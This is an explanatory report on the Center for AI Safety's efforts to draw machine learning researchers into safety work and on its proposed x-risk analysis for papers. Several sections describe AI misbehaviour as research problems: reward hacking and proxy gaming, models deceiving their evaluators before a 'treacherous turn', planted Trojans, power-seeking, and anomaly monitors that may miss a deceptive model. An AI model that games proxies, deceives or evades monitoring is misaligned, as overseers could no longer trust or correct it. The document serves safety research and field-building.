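# The Center for AI Safety's field-building among machine learning researchers and its proposal for existential-risk analysis in papers

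## What the Center for AI Safety set out to do among machine learning researchers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022 to reduce what it calls societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence. People outside the field know it mainly for the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about extinction that hundreds of experts and public figures signed in 2023. By then, Hendrycks and a handful of collaborators had spent more than a year and a half trying to get ordinary machine learning (ML) researchers, the people who train and test neural networks in universities and companies, to work on safety. They tried a research agenda, a course, workshops, prizes and a questionnaire that authors could attach to their papers.

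Field-building means increasing the number of people in a research field or changing what they work on, as distinct from doing the research oneself. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing that year, lists it as one of the organisation's three pillars, alongside research and advocacy. Hendrycks went by hand through the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the biggest machine learning conferences, and judged that about 2 percent had to do with safety. He and his co-author Thomas Woodside wanted the share across the whole field to be above 30 percent.

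A worry about existential risk, or x-risk, motivated this work. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) define it as a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent loss of control to machines would also count. They argue that severe events are worth preparing for even if they are unlikely, and note that some estimates put the chance of such an outcome in the next century in single-digit percentages.

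### The people and an earlier attempt

Hendrycks earned his doctorate in machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, and had a reputation in the field independent of his work on catastrophic risk. According to the biography in his *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, he developed GELU, a mathematical function used in the neurons of GPT and other networks, and created MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that became a leading test of language models. Mantas Mazeika, then at the University of Illinois, wrote the x-risk paper with him. Woodside, a Yale undergraduate on leave, co-wrote a series of posts on strategy and managed the Center's first summer course.

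The research agenda came before the Center existed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out four areas of work: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks's co-authors were Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, all names a sceptical reader would recognise. The paper defined ML safety as machine learning research that aims to make the adoption of the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and "long-tail" (rare and extreme) risks, which covers existential risk without naming it.

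Five years earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had tried something similar in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They treated safety as a matter of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and identified five practical problems. A system with the wrong objective may cause side effects or practise "reward hacking", collecting its reward without doing the job. Supervision is hard when an objective is impractical to evaluate often. A system that is still learning may explore dangerously, or meet conditions unlike those it trained on. A robotics student could work on any of these without holding an opinion about extinction, which the paper's abstract doesn't mention. Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 agenda, so the agenda was partly a second attempt by some of the same people.

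### Why researchers looked hard to reach

In 2021, talk of human-level AI still carried a stigma in much of academia. Earlier waves of AI research had promised a great deal and collapsed, and researchers who speculated about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the range of a human mind) risked sounding unserious. The Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, a 2022 call for short explainers, quotes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg on how colleagues ten or twelve years earlier would roll their eyes at the idea and walk away, though he added that fewer did so each year. It was harder to convince people of the risks from AGI than of AGI itself, since they first had to accept that AGI might arrive.

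Hendrycks and Woodside thought that even the word "safety" put people off unless it came with a respectable topic such as adversarial robustness, the study of how models withstand inputs designed to fool them. They also suspected motivated reasoning among researchers who had built careers on making models more capable, since accepting that capable models are dangerous would mean feeling guilty or making a difficult change of subject. They said that effective altruists, their own side, likewise have an incentive to think the most important research happens among effective altruists. Hendrycks later explained, in a post with Woodside, that much of the academic audience for the 2021 agenda would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

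They admitted that this was mostly a personal impression, and in 2022 they knew of no recent survey of what experts thought about AI safety. The impression is plausible and fits Legg's recollection, but they based their whole choice of how to address researchers on it.

The Center for AI Safety tried to work through the field's own habits, such as competing on benchmarks. A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a standard test with fixed data and scoring that lets rival groups compare their methods. Machine learning researchers compete to raise their scores, so whoever writes a good benchmark for a safety problem can hope to draw people to the problem without persuading them of anything else. The Center's later *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered $50,000 to $100,000 per prize for benchmarks that would motivate or advance research to reduce existential risk, with submissions open until August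 2023.

The other habit is the conference workshop. Machine learning researchers publish chiefly at conferences, and large conferences host smaller, independently run workshops on particular topics. Researchers submit papers to a workshop and, if the organisers accept them, present them to other participants. *NeurIPS 2022 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) invited anyone interested to propose a workshop, and left participation, content and publicity to the organisers. This arrangement is attractive to a group with an unfashionable subject because the group can hold an event on its own theme at a prestigious conference, though it has no say over the papers in the main programme.

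### What happened when

- September 2021: Hendrycks and three co-authors publish the *Unsolved Problems* agenda.
- June 2022: Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, the fifth of their Pragmatic AI Safety posts, restate much of the agenda in terms of existential risk.
- 2022: Hendrycks and Mazeika publish their guide to x-risk analysis, with the questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", as an appendix.
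- Summer 2022: ML Safety Scholars, a paid online course mainly for undergraduates, admits just over 100 students, as Woodside, in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, reports.
- December 2022: the ML Safety Workshop takes place at NeurIPS, with $100,000 in prizes.
- 2023: two online cohorts of Introduction to ML Safety take in about 100 students, researchers and engineers.
- 2024: the Center launches a further online course, with 240 participants, and sets up SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45*.
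- 2025: SafeBench ends, and the Center for AI Safety announces $250,000 for eight winners out of nearly 100 submissions.

The agenda of September 2021 left the argument about existential risk unstated. Nine months later, in 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks made that argument area by area, though on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers already took the subject seriously. The workshop then brought explicit discussion of existential risk to a mainstream audience. The organisers' announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, described it as the first workshop at a top machine learning conference, to their knowledge, to emphasise and explicitly discuss x-risks. The Center's people therefore used both implicit and explicit approaches with researchers, not a single "CAIS strategy".

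The enrolment figures also cover different kinds of people. ML Safety Scholars taught mostly undergraduates, the 2023 cohorts mixed students with working engineers, and the Center describes its later course, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, as a non-technical introduction. Readers can therefore learn little about established machine learning researchers from the combined total.

### A proposal and a prize condition

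Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed the x-risk sheet as a tool to help researchers analyse their own safety papers. They had no power to make anyone fill one in.

X-risk analysis became a condition for half of the $100,000 in prize money at the 2022 workshop. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, that half was for papers that discussed how they related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI, and the other half was for the best papers. The workshop announcement also required the analysis to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies for reducing it. An author who wrote nothing about catastrophe could therefore still compete for a best-paper award.

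The Center's published list of its active and past projects includes no scheme in which a conference, workshop or journal made the sheet or the analysis compulsory. This is weak evidence that none did, since a list of one organisation's projects would not necessarily include a rule that somebody else's conference adopted. The record shows only that the sheet was voluntary as its inventors proposed it, and that the analysis was a way to win extra money at the workshop.

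### The Center's field-building in 2026

By November 2026 the Center had stopped doing much of this. Its web page, *CAIS Field Building*, lists the NeurIPS workshop as a past project, along with a 2022 competition to detect Trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model that appear only when a trigger is present) and 2022 awards for papers on adversarial robustness. The page does not list ML Safety Scholars or the x-risk sheet among past or current projects. The Scholars programme has a loose successor in Introduction to ML Safety, which offers discussion groups, mentorship and a small stipend, but the sheet has no obvious successor.

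The projects still on the active list include the two courses, $2,000 scholarships for students who find a research mentor in ML safety, a newsletter, a fellowship, and a cluster of powerful computers that safety researchers can use for free. The cluster had around 200 users by November 2023 and supported 77 papers in 2024. The list also includes Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions that tests general capabilities (a model's broad competence) more than safety.

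An entry on this page is weak evidence that a programme is still taking people, because the page also lists SafeBench as active more than a year after the Center announced the winners. There is better evidence for the fellowship. The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026), an advertisement from March, invites scholars in economics, law, international relations and neighbouring disciplines, rather than machine learning researchers, to spend three funded months on questions such as the distribution of power and the oversight of AI developers. The Center still produces technical work itself. In September 2026 it released CheatBench, a benchmark for reward gaming in AI agents, with Mazeika and Hendrycks among its authors. But most of its efforts to discuss catastrophe with machine learning researchers at their own conferences took place in 2022 and 2023, so those are the years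 in which to look for their effects.

### Three things that "more concerned" could mean

Catastrophic concern here means believing, seriously enough to affect one's choices, that advanced AI could cause harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. A claim that a programme turned researchers toward this concern could refer to any of three outcomes.

One outcome is that researchers wrote about catastrophe when asked. This is the easiest outcome to observe, because the text can be read, and the easiest to buy. A doctoral student with a finished paper on Trojans can add a page on existential risk because $50,000 is on offer, without believing any of it.

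Another is that they came to believe something new. The evidence for this is usually a survey, so the wording of the question matters a lot. Woodside's survey of ML Safety Scholars graduates asked whether the course had made them think AI safety a more important problem. A student could answer yes because she had learned how few people work on it, without thinking a disaster any more probable. Thinking the problem more important and thinking a disaster more likely are both changes of belief, but evidence of one shouldn't be treated as evidence of the other.

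The last is that they changed their research, which doesn't require belief. A computer vision researcher might move into anomaly detection because a new benchmark looks winnable and the computing is free. But a convinced student may have no practical way to switch, because students in machine learning usually work on whatever their adviser has a grant for.

Whether the Center needed to change researchers' beliefs as well as their research depends on what one thinks makes AI safe. If the main obstacle is technical, changing the research might be enough, since a defence against adversarial attacks works equally well whatever its inventor thinks about extinction. But Hendrycks and Mazeika, drawing on the study of industrial accidents, also counted safety culture, the attitudes and beliefs of the people who build a system, among the causes of disaster. They quoted the judgement that it is the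 most important thing to fix. On that account, a field full of people who do safety work without believing in the danger would still lack part of what safety requires, perhaps the most important part.

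## The case for recruiting with ordinary problems and leaving catastrophe implicit

Hendrycks and his three co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for researchers who didn't believe AI posed a danger of extinction and might never believe it. It opens with hospitals, roads and military command centres, where a faulty model could kill people now. To argue against delay, they cited a defence report's estimate that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also pointed to the internet, whose designers didn't have safety or security in mind and which is still not fully secure after decades of patches. They warned that competition pushes companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months and killed 346 people.

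An appendix ties the agenda together with an idea from safety engineering, which Woodside and Hendrycks later wrote as a formula:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The appendix illustrates risk reduction with a wet floor. A fan dries the floor sooner, a warning sign keeps people off it, and a young person who slips will probably be hurt less than an old one. Because risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, reducing any of them reduces the risk, even if the rest of the problem is unsolved. Robustness research makes systems less vulnerable, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment makes the system itself less hazardous. Systemic safety, like the fan, deals with hazards in the surroundings.

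### Four areas, twelve problems

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses robustness to cover both rare events and deliberate attacks. It calls for tests much stranger than the usual ones, such as simulated worlds that suffer sudden, irreversible shocks. It also encourages researchers to study attacks whose alterations a person can see, or that the defender doesn't know about in advance.

Monitoring includes anomaly detection, or noticing inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before. It also includes getting models to report their confidence accurately and to say only what they believe. The remaining problem is hidden functionality, such as Trojans (mostly called backdoors in the paper) and abilities that nobody planned, like the arithmetic GPT-3 picked up as it grew. One suggestion was to plant flaws in a model and see whether a detection method finds them.

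The alignment problems concern a system's goals. Researchers would teach models about wellbeing and fairness, get them to act on what they have learned, and design agents that prefer reversible actions. They would also work on proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a stand-in measure of what people want without delivering it. The oddest proposal is to build machines that do moral philosophy, starting with one that can score highly in the philosophy olympiad.

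Systemic safety uses machine learning to protect the institutions around a model. Researchers could build tools that detect intruders and patch insecure code, or forecasting systems that help political leaders in a crisis.

### How much the paper left unsaid

The 2021 agenda did not make the same argument as the Center's extinction statement. The terms "existential risk" and "AGI" don't appear in the body of the paper. It cites a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger with "Human Existential Safety" in its title, but describes it as a commentary on research directions and on safety with multiple stakeholders.

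They did write about disasters, including Chernobyl and the close calls of the Cold War, and they hinted at existential risk. One passage warns that advanced agents might learn to deceive the people monitoring them, and compares this to digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" under observation. The plainest statement of the risk is in an appendix that rates each problem's importance. The lowest rating means that progress on the problem reduces the risk of catastrophes, the middle one that it directly reduces risks from "potential permanent catastrophes", and the highest that it does so for the more plausible permanent catastrophes. Five of the twelve problems got the highest rating: anomaly detection, representative outputs (honesty and calibration), hidden functionality, value learning and proxy gaming. A permanent catastrophe is close to what the Center means by an existential one,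 but a reader who stopped at the conclusion would not have seen these ratings.

Hendrycks kept to this approach with some audiences even after he had spoken publicly about extinction. His summary of the agenda, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute on 28 May 2023, opens with the Boeing crashes and doesn't mention existential risk. Two days later the Center released the Statement on AI Risk.

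### The strategy in Hendrycks's own terms

Hendrycks had explained the choice in 2021 in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, the researcher Rohin Shah's digest for people who already followed alignment research. He wrote that the authors avoided phrases such as "AGI" so as not to alienate readers. Instead, they left existential risks implicit, hinted at them, or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". He said research exclusively about AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many people in industry.

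He argued first that the agenda's problems needed thousands of researchers, more than the effective altruism community could supply, and he wanted over a third of the machine learning field working on safety. Desirable properties in machine learning come from many small improvements, and a few people with "the purest intentions" cannot produce enough of them. A larger community would also make safety methods cheaper, so developers would be more likely to adopt them.

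To attract those researchers, Hendrycks proposed offering interesting problems, making safety work prestigious, and setting aside "alignment philosophy arguments." He told the alignment community to stop sneering at people who worked on near-term problems and to welcome serious researchers who had no interest in effective altruism. He also wanted safety research to include the subfields where researchers already worked. Most of them studied deep learning for text or images, so an agenda confined to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, would have excluded them. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter introduced his ML Safety Newsletter, which he designed to be "palatable" to the broader field.

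This is a good way to recruit people who are indifferent to existential risk. A doctoral student needs a problem that reviewers respect and that she can make progress on before her funding runs out, and the agenda offers several.

Hendrycks explained to the newsletter's readers how the problems connect to existential risk, which he had left out when writing for academics. Several of his entries refer to a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until people can no longer correct it.

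| Problem | Reason given to academics (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Reason given to alignment readers (Alignment Newsletter) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Self-driving cars misread unusual stop signs | A powerful system could go off the rails in a novel situation |
| Adversarial robustness | Attackers can slip malware past detectors | Models that stand in for human values must resist exploitation |
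| Anomaly detection | Operators need warning of hazards and misuse | It can expose deceptive or rogue systems and engineered microbes |
| Representative outputs | Operators must know when to trust a model | Honest models avoid many treacherous turns |
| Hidden functionality | A Trojan could let an intruder into a building | Finding it helps avoid treacherous turns |
| Value learning | Clicks and watch time leave out wellbeing | Powerful systems will need superhuman skill at learning human values |
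| Turning values into action | Moral knowledge doesn't guarantee moral conduct | Safe outcomes require models that pursue human values |
| Proxy gaming | A boat-racing agent scored highly without finishing | "Obvious" |
| Value clarification | New technology raises unsettled ethical questions | People could lock in bad values |
| Unintended consequences | Platforms that maximised clicks addicted users | Models could accidentally work against human values |
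| Cybersecurity | Attacks can destroy power grids | Software flaws could let powerful models spread |
| Decision-making | Misunderstandings nearly caused nuclear war | Leaders could govern advanced systems badly in a crisis |

Some of these links are short, and others need several steps.

### From adversarial examples to proxy gaming

To make a standard adversarial example, an attacker takes an image x that a network classifies correctly and adds a change δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change (in one common version, the largest change to any single pixel), and ε is the largest size allowed. The defender wants a network that still classifies x + δ correctly for every permitted δ.

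Now suppose the network estimates how good an outcome is instead of labelling images. Developers train it to do this because nobody can write human values down as a formula. Call its score U, the true value V and the network's error e, so that U = V + e. A second, more capable system then searches for the actions with the highest U. Some actions will score well because they are good, and others because e is large. A more powerful search is more likely to find the large errors. Even without any malice towards the network, the searching system benefits from its mistakes, as the attacker does.

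In the boat-racing game, the agent earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, which did no harm outside the game. To get from this example to existential risk, one has to imagine a system that can act widely in the world and pursues a proxy score that differs from what people want. Robustness would help because if gaming the proxy becomes hard enough, Woodside and Hendrycks argued, the system may have to pursue the real objective to get a high score.

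The academic paper already contained most of this chain. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness, and left out only how bad the outcome could be. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, later made the connection to alignment explicit in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which argues that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to attack and that this poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals.

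The weak point is the limit ε. A system gaming a proxy can choose any action open to it, including actions nothing like the training examples, so a better defence against tiny pixel changes may not help much. The agenda did urge researchers to look beyond small alterations, but academic readers could ignore that advice and still publish, because most of the subfield studied small alterations.

### From unusual inputs to deceptive systems

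An anomaly detector typically scores how much each input differs from the training data and flags inputs whose score passes a threshold. A threshold that is too low produces so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention, and one that is too high causes them to miss the hazard. In 2021, detectors for large-scale images couldn't reliably flag even random noise of a previously unseen kind.

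The same method could apply to behaviour. Suppose a company monitors how people use its model, and somebody wants help with a new weapon. That person has a reason to try an unfamiliar approach, because the company can already spot the familiar ones. A detector could flag the unfamiliar approach, trigger a fail-safe and send the case to a human.

To catch a deceptive system, the detector would monitor the model itself. A model trained to earn human approval may learn to deceive its evaluators because deception earns more approval. If its actions start to differ from its past behaviour, an alarm could give operators time to shut it down before a treacherous turn. Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter that he would have enjoyed discussing this use of anomaly detection at length in the paper, along with its use against engineered microorganisms and "black balls", technologies that by default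 destroy the civilisation that invents them.

This argument is more convincing for misuse than for deception. A detector responds to novelty, and a deceptive model that looks ordinary may give it little to detect until the model acts. Woodside and Hendrycks recorded a related criticism, that detecting a rogue model won't help if it is already virtually unstoppable. They wanted detectors that give substantial lead time, which is much harder than telling cats from random noise.

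By 2025 leading laboratories treated several of the agenda's problems as bearing on catastrophic risk. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers meant to catch attempts to trick the model into helping with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, which made robustness and misuse detection part of its protection against mass death. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks cyberattack ability as one of three main routes to severe harm. Google DeepMind added an approach to deceptive AI to its Frontier Safety Framework the same year. Anthropic's classifiers were meant to stop people, though, while Hendrycks's reason for working on robustness was that a second system could game a proxy. The classifiers therefore support his choice of robustness as a problem more than his reason for it.

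### Pragmatic AI Safety

In 2022 Woodside and Hendrycks named the approach Pragmatic AI Safety and defended it more fully. They presented it as a complement to existing safety research and based it on three commitments.

The Center for AI Safety wanted to keep the research habits that had worked in machine learning. Despite the faults of its conferences and citation counts, the field had produced superhuman poker programs and large advances in predicting how proteins fold. Its researchers break a distant goal into small experiments, measure progress objectively and have to convince anonymous reviewers. They can already measure how often a method finds a Trojan planted in a model, although nobody can yet measure whether a future superintelligence is safe.

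They also wanted to minimise capabilities externalities, which are increases in a model's general competence that come as a side effect of safety research. These matter more as recruitment succeeds, because a side effect that is tolerable from ten researchers could be dangerous from ten thousand. Adversarial robustness and anomaly detection seemed to meet this goal, because adversarial training made image classifiers considerably less accurate on ordinary pictures and most work on anomaly detection left the finished model unchanged.

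Lastly, they took a sociotechnical view, in which accidents can stem from social pressure, regulation and safety culture as well as from faulty parts. On this view, recruiting mainstream researchers is worthwhile even if their papers solve little, because people from the same field will build the dangerous systems. Woodside and Hendrycks listed community building and a better safety culture among the reasons to study adversarial robustness.

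Their *Open problems in AI X-Risk* shows how little of the research had to change for a different audience. In the 2021 paper, the example of a Trojan is a face-recognition system that admits an intruder who wears a particular piece of jewellery. In the 2022 post, it is an AI agent that receives a secret instruction and carries out a destructive plan, and the purpose of finding Trojans is to practise predicting treacherous turns. Researchers would do much the same experiments in either case. The post also raises adversarial robustness from the middle importance rating to the top one, and adds areas such as "power-averseness", which means training models not to acquire more power than they need.

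The post lists criticisms of each area, unlike the 2021 academic paper, including that real hidden behaviour may look nothing like a planted Trojan. Readers who already worried about existential risk therefore got both the argument for each problem's relevance and reasons to doubt it, while the academics Hendrycks hoped to recruit got much less of either from the paper.

### Whether concern carries over from present risks

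Hendrycks also expected ordinary safety work to prepare people for stranger dangers. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that if the community didn't get on board with mitigating existing risks, it would be harder to get it to mitigate "less familiar and unprecedented risks". That covers only the case where the community doesn't get on board. Recruiting with ordinary problems will lead to concern about catastrophe only if success with existing risks also makes it easier to get people to work on unfamiliar ones, and Hendrycks offered no evidence that it does.

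Recruiting with ordinary problems might help without changing anyone's beliefs. A researcher who has spent five years breaking defences could apply her skills to a deceptive model. Reviewers who are used to safety papers may be less dismissive of an unusual one. If safety becomes prestigious, ambitious students will want to work on it.

Recruiting with ordinary problems will change researchers' beliefs about catastrophic risk only if they come to see the present failures they work on as mild cases of something much worse. When the recruiter leaves catastrophe implicit, researchers have to make that connection themselves or hear it from somebody else. They could just as reasonably conclude that safety is a matter of ordinary engineering, which is taking care of it.

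Adversarial robustness offers a rough test of the assumption that work on present vulnerabilities reliably makes researchers receptive to unfamiliar dangers, because the subfield was popular before the agenda came out. Hendrycks and colleagues rated it among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and one paper in the area had more than 10,000 citations by 2022. If the assumption were right, a subfield of that size should have shown some sign of it, yet Hendrycks still thought that most academics would reject research about AGI. This is only mild evidence against the assumption. Many robustness researchers had probably never heard anyone connect their work with proxy gaming, and Hendrycks was describing academics in general, so the robustness specialists may have been more receptive than their colleagues.

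A better test would follow researchers from before they took up a safety problem until some years afterwards, and compare them with colleagues who had stayed in, say, image generation. If concern about catastrophe rose no faster in the safety group, that would be strong evidence against the assumption. Finding that robustness researchers worry more than their colleagues at a single point in time wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because people who are already worried may choose robustness. Hendrycks, for example, went into AI to reduce existential risk and took up anomaly detection and robustness afterwards.

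## The case for asking authors to analyse existential risk

A researcher can work on robustness for years without connecting it to extinction, and a recruiter who doesn't state the connection won't change that. In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that authors explain this connection in their papers. Their guide starts with methods from safety engineering and ends with the 15 questions of the x-risk sheet.

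"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" presents a sheet designed mainly for researchers who already care about existential risk, and the sheet's wording reflects this. The paper argues that much safety research already aims to reduce existential risk, but that its literature lacks a grounded discussion of risk and relies on half-formed ideas about what might go wrong. Researchers could claim to make advanced AI safer without naming the danger or considering whether their results might bring it closer. If they have to write out the steps in their reasoning, readers can look for the weak ones. The analysis is also meant to help outsiders judge what a piece of research contributes.

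### The risk equation and nines of reliability

The 2021 agenda had already treated risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika define the terms more carefully. A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is the extent to which people or systems face it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact, so the equation doesn't require numerical estimates.

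They then add a term for recovery:

Risk = (hazard × exposure × vulnerability) / ability to cope

If people lose control of a very capable system, their ability to cope, which is the equation's denominator, may be zero, making the risk infinite. This fits the definition of an existential risk as permanent. But it also prevents the equation from ranking existential risks, since every hazard with a zero denominator has infinite risk, whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion. An author who wants to compare two such hazards has to compare their numerators.

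The "nines of reliability" deal with probability. If p is the chance that things go right, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A 90 percent chance of success is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.99 percent is four. The number of nines can also be fractional. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe over the next century means a 95 percent chance of avoiding it, or about 1.3 nines.

The logarithm matters because, if the chance of an existential catastrophe is the same every year, each extra nine multiplies civilisation's expected lifespan by ten. At 1 percent a year (two nines), civilisation lasts about 100 years on average. A third nine cuts the yearly chance to 0.1 percent and raises the average to about 1,000 years, and a fourth raises it to about 10,000. The fourth nine removes only 0.09 percentage points of yearly risk, compared with 0.9 for the third, but it adds ten times as many expected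 years. For most products, the remaining risk is acceptable beyond some level of reliability, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risk has no such level, because people can't tolerate a permanent failure even once.

They admit that the constant yearly chance is a simplification. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has measured p for existential catastrophe. Counting nines gives researchers a reason to keep improving safety after the first successes, but it doesn't show how many nines a given paper has added.

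### Direct and diffuse effects

A paper has a direct effect if it addresses a particular kind of failure, as a paper on detecting Trojans does. It has a diffuse effect if it changes the conditions in which accidents happen, for instance by making a safety feature cheaper or by reducing false alarms so that operators keep paying attention to the real ones. The size of a safety team and competitive pressure are also diffuse factors.

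Older accident analysis traced disasters back through a chain of events to a root cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on the systems-safety researcher Nancy Leveson and others to argue that complex systems fail through feedback loops and many interacting causes. They think it is a mistake to demand that every safety paper show how its result would directly prevent a disaster.

This is fair to a lot of useful research, but it also makes the analysis much easier to pass. Almost any competent safety paper could claim to improve "safety culture", and a reviewer would struggle to disprove the claim.

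### Eight speculative hazards

Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight dangers that they think AI safety research should prevent. They call these dangers speculative and match each one to research that might make it less likely.

| Hazard | What could happen | Research that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | A rogue group copies a powerful system and uses it to cause mass harm | Cyberdefence, decision tools for leaders, cooperative AI, anomaly detection |
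| Enfeeblement | People delegate so much that they lose the skills to govern themselves | Value clarification, moral decision-making, power aversion |
| Eroded epistemics | Personalised disinformation ruins people's ability to agree on facts | Honest AI, decision tools for leaders |
| Proxy misspecification | A system pursues a measurable stand-in for human values to an extreme | Adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, moral decision-making, value clarification |
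| Value lock-in | A small group uses AI to impose its values permanently | Moral decision-making, value clarification, interpretable uncertainty, cooperative AI |
| Emergent functionality | A model acquires abilities or goals that nobody expected | Anomaly detection, transparency |
| Deception | A system misleads people because that wins approval more efficiently | Honest AI, anomaly detection, Trojan research, cooperative AI |
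| Power-seeking | A system gathers power because power helps with most goals | Power aversion, cooperative AI |

Several of these risks don't require an AI with goals of its own. With weaponisation and lock-in, the danger can come entirely from the people using the system, so an author who regards rogue AI as science fiction could still write honestly about either.

The evidence in 2022 was stronger for some risks than for others. Machine learning had already advanced aerial combat and the design of chemical weapons. The guide's precedent for deception involved humans rather than AI, as Volkswagen had programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. The main support for power-seeking was a mathematical proof about idealised agents that always choose the best available policy, which real systems don't do.

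Nobody could experiment on a superhuman system, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend "microcosms", meaning present-day problems that share an important feature with a future one. A planted Trojan, for example, is a microcosm of a treacherous turn. They advise against making these problems as realistic as possible, because futuristic constraints may make a problem too hard for current methods to make any progress on. They are sceptical of researchers who try to prove on a whiteboard that an ideal system would be completely safe. Experiments don't correct such work, and it doesn't reach the engineers who will build the real system. They accept that abstract work can clarify goals and uncover new ways of failing. Their preference for experiments suits machine learning researchers, who can take up existential risk while continuing to do ordinary machine learning.

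### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

An author also needs a way to choose among so many possible problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika rate twelve of them from one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much risk would fall if researchers made substantial progress on the problem, neglectedness is how little attention it gets, and tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring.

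Nine of the twelve problems have the top rating for importance, so that rating hardly helps anyone choose between them. The neglectedness ratings are more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the product of the three factors should influence the choice, though they don't calculate it. Multiplying their dots gives 18 for honest AI, power aversion, moral decision-making and cyberdefence, 12 for anomaly detection and Trojans, 6 for adversarial robustness and 3 for transparency. The dots are rough estimates, so small differences aren't meaningful, but the gap between 18 and 6 is large enough to matter.

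A newcomer who took the ratings seriously would probably avoid adversarial robustness because it was crowded, even though it was one of the easiest topics for recruiting mainstream researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika intend the ratings for one person deciding where to put a little more effort. If a whole community left the crowded problems, they would become neglected.

### The balance between safety and capabilities

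The most distinctive part of the guide is about safety research that makes things worse. A more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage, whether acting for itself or for someone else. Being knowledgeable and quick-witted doesn't make an agent honest or kind. Improving a safety score by making the whole model smarter therefore has mixed effects.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with three models. Model B scores higher than the baseline, Model A, on a safety measure and about the same on general capabilities. Model C scores higher than A on both. B clearly improves safety, but C's extra capability is an externality that might cancel its safety gain.

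In practice, safety and general capabilities tend to improve together. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data before its specific task, makes models both more accurate and more robust. Work aimed at safety can also improve capabilities. Researchers who train language models on people's preferences often describe this as teaching human values, but users prefer smarter models, so the training can amount to making the model more intelligent. Work on truthfulness can have the same effect, because truthfulness combines calibration (having confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty with accuracy, which is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

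They advise researchers to report two measurements. One measures the safety goal, such as how well a model resists attacks. The other tracks general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, or reward in Atari games. More cautious researchers can aim for no appreciable change in the capabilities measure.

Anomaly detection shows why one measure isn't enough. Detectors are commonly scored by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen anomaly higher than a randomly chosen normal input, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this measure against ImageNet accuracy for a range of models and found that more accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies, even though nobody had tried to improve their anomaly detection.

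Suppose each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of anomaly detection. One team builds a network that is 4 points more accurate and 2 points better at detecting anomalies. Another team improves detection by 2 points without changing accuracy. Both could report the same gain in detection, but the first team's gain is only what one would expect from the higher accuracy, and the field would have reached it anyway. The plot showed that gains like the second team's were possible.

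Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". Taken literally, this is a poor target, because the ratio rises if a model gets worse at everything except safety. Their practical advice avoids this problem by calling for separate safety and capabilities figures.

Later work gives some support for keeping safety and capability separate. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tests eight models as agents that operate phones, and compares how well they do ordinary tasks with how often they choose safely at a critical moment. The safety score counts only cases where the model produced a relevant action. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.0 percent of the ordinary tasks and chose safely 88.0 percent of the time. MobileAgent 3.5 completed almost as many, 52.8 percent, but chose safely only 31.4 percent of the time. Across the eight models, the correlation between the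 two scores was weak, at 0.24, though eight is a small sample.

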